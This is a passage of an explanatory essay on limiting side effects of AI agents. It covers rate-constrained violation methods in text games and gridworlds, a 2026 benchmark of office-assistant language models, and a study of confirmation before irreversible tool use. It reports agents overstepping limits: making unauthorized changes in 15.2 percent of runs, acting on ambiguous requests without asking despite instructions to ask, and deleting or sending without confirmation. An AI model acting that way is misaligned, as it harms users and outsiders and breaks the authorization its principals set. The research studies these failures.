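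A second test used text adventure games in which choices can involve lying, stealing or hurting people. The games don't let the agent do nothing, so the baseline was whichever choice involved the fewest violations. In one game, a 10 percent target reduced the average violation rate from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and the average reward from 54 to 49. In another, the same target reduced the violation rate from 30 to 8.2 percent, but the agent earned about a quarter less reward.

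They also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where an agent crosses land that is full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. Ordinary AUP's fixed $\lambda$ made the agent wait too long in winter. When both methods harmed animals on about 23 percent of steps, the adjustable version earned 70 points and ordinary AUP earned 62.

Somebody has to define the loss, so this method relies on a judgement about which outcomes are harmful, as a duty would. But it treats the limit as an allowance. An agent that has behaved well for 19 steps is in effect allowed another violation, and no one would say that good behaviour earns an exception to a duty not to plant security flaws or injure people. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling an average rate is not well suited to preventing very rare catastrophes.

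### Permission instead of options

Recent work on language models that handle email and calendars often counts a change as a side effect if the user didn't authorize it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and a program flagged every other change, apart from minor bookkeeping. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

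The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and about half of these runs affected someone outside the organization. When the request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, despite instructions to ask. Models that completed more tasks weren't generally more careful. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the user's goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

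*Task Success Is Not Enough* says that this measure records breaches of authorization and not their consequences. It is therefore different from a measure of harm or of lost options. An unrequested comment on a support ticket counts as a breach even if it helps everyone. Deleting a file at the user's request doesn't count, even if the user later regrets it.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, combine permission with a concern for lost options. They label each tool by whether it only computes something, reads information, makes a correctable change, or makes an irreversible one. An agent must ask for confirmation before using a tool of the last kind. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it, whereas a calendar event can be moved back.

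Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training on examples raised its success rate there from 53 to 99 percent. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly, because the model had learned to associate it with particular tool names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

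The labels protect options because they mark changes that nobody can undo. The request for confirmation fits Quinn's view that people should have a say over what happens to their own things, and it is appropriate even when the agent is sure the change would be an improvement. But the user who confirms is not always the person who loses something. If a user agrees to cancel a meeting, the others who planned to attend have had no say.
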